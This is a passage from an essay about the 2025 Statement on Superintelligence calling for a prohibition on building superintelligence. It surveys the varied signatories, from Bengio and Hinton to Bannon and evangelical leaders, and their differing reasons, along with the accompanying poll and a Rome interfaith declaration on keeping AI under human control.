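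A limit that far away doesn't tell us whether somebody will build a superintelligence this century. Becker's charge of hubris also differs from the Pope's. Becker thinks the builders are arrogant to believe they can do it, while the story of Babel is about builders who could do what they planned. If Becker is right, nobody needs a treaty to stop superintelligence, but if he is wrong about what is possible, criticizing the builders' motives won't protect anyone from it.

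An advocate can support a halt without being a techno-utopian. Yudkowsky claims that everyone would die, which would also be bad for people who never wanted to live to 1,000 or settle the galaxy. Carlsmith writes that fundamentalist Christians and deep ecologists have their own reasons to prevent it.

### One prohibition for opposite aims

Some of them have joined forces. On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should end only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and when the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

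The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Benanti, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cites Moore, one of Trump's earliest supporters, as evidence that the religious right is worried, although the White House was dismissing such fears at the time.

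Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence gave very different reasons, some of which Hardin (2026) collects in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bengio explained what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he expects to get there. Russell said the proposal wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to pursue it. Moore thought creating such machines was dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Mark Beall warned of "the ultimate expression of human hubris", but he was describing superintelligence without proper safeguards, and Yudkowsky could have made the same complaint.

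Technological optimists and critics who call the project hubris can sign the same statement because it sets conditions for going ahead without saying whether anyone should hope to meet them. Bengio treats the conditions as a list of work to do, while someone who thinks the whole project is idolatrous can sign expecting that nobody will ever meet them. The second condition, public support, gives that person a say even after the first, scientific agreement on safety, is met, because most of the public could still think it was wrong to build a machine that scientists considered safe.

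Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, cares mostly about the prohibition itself. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he reads it as barring anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He values the statement for making widely known how many people object, and doesn't think it has to recommend a particular policy. Its vagueness helps hold the signatories together, but a government acting on the statement would have to decide which training runs to stop, who counts as the scientific community and how to measure public support.

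The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race, which goes further than the poll supports, because a person can want more regulation and still want American companies to build superintelligence first.

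The day after the statement, Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome signed a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Kim and Moore among them, alongside the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman. Thiel would presumably be suspicious of Christians who want an international authority to hold back science, but Yudkowsky, an atheist, also wants what these leaders asked for. They might disagree with him if he ever said that an aligned superintelligence was ready.
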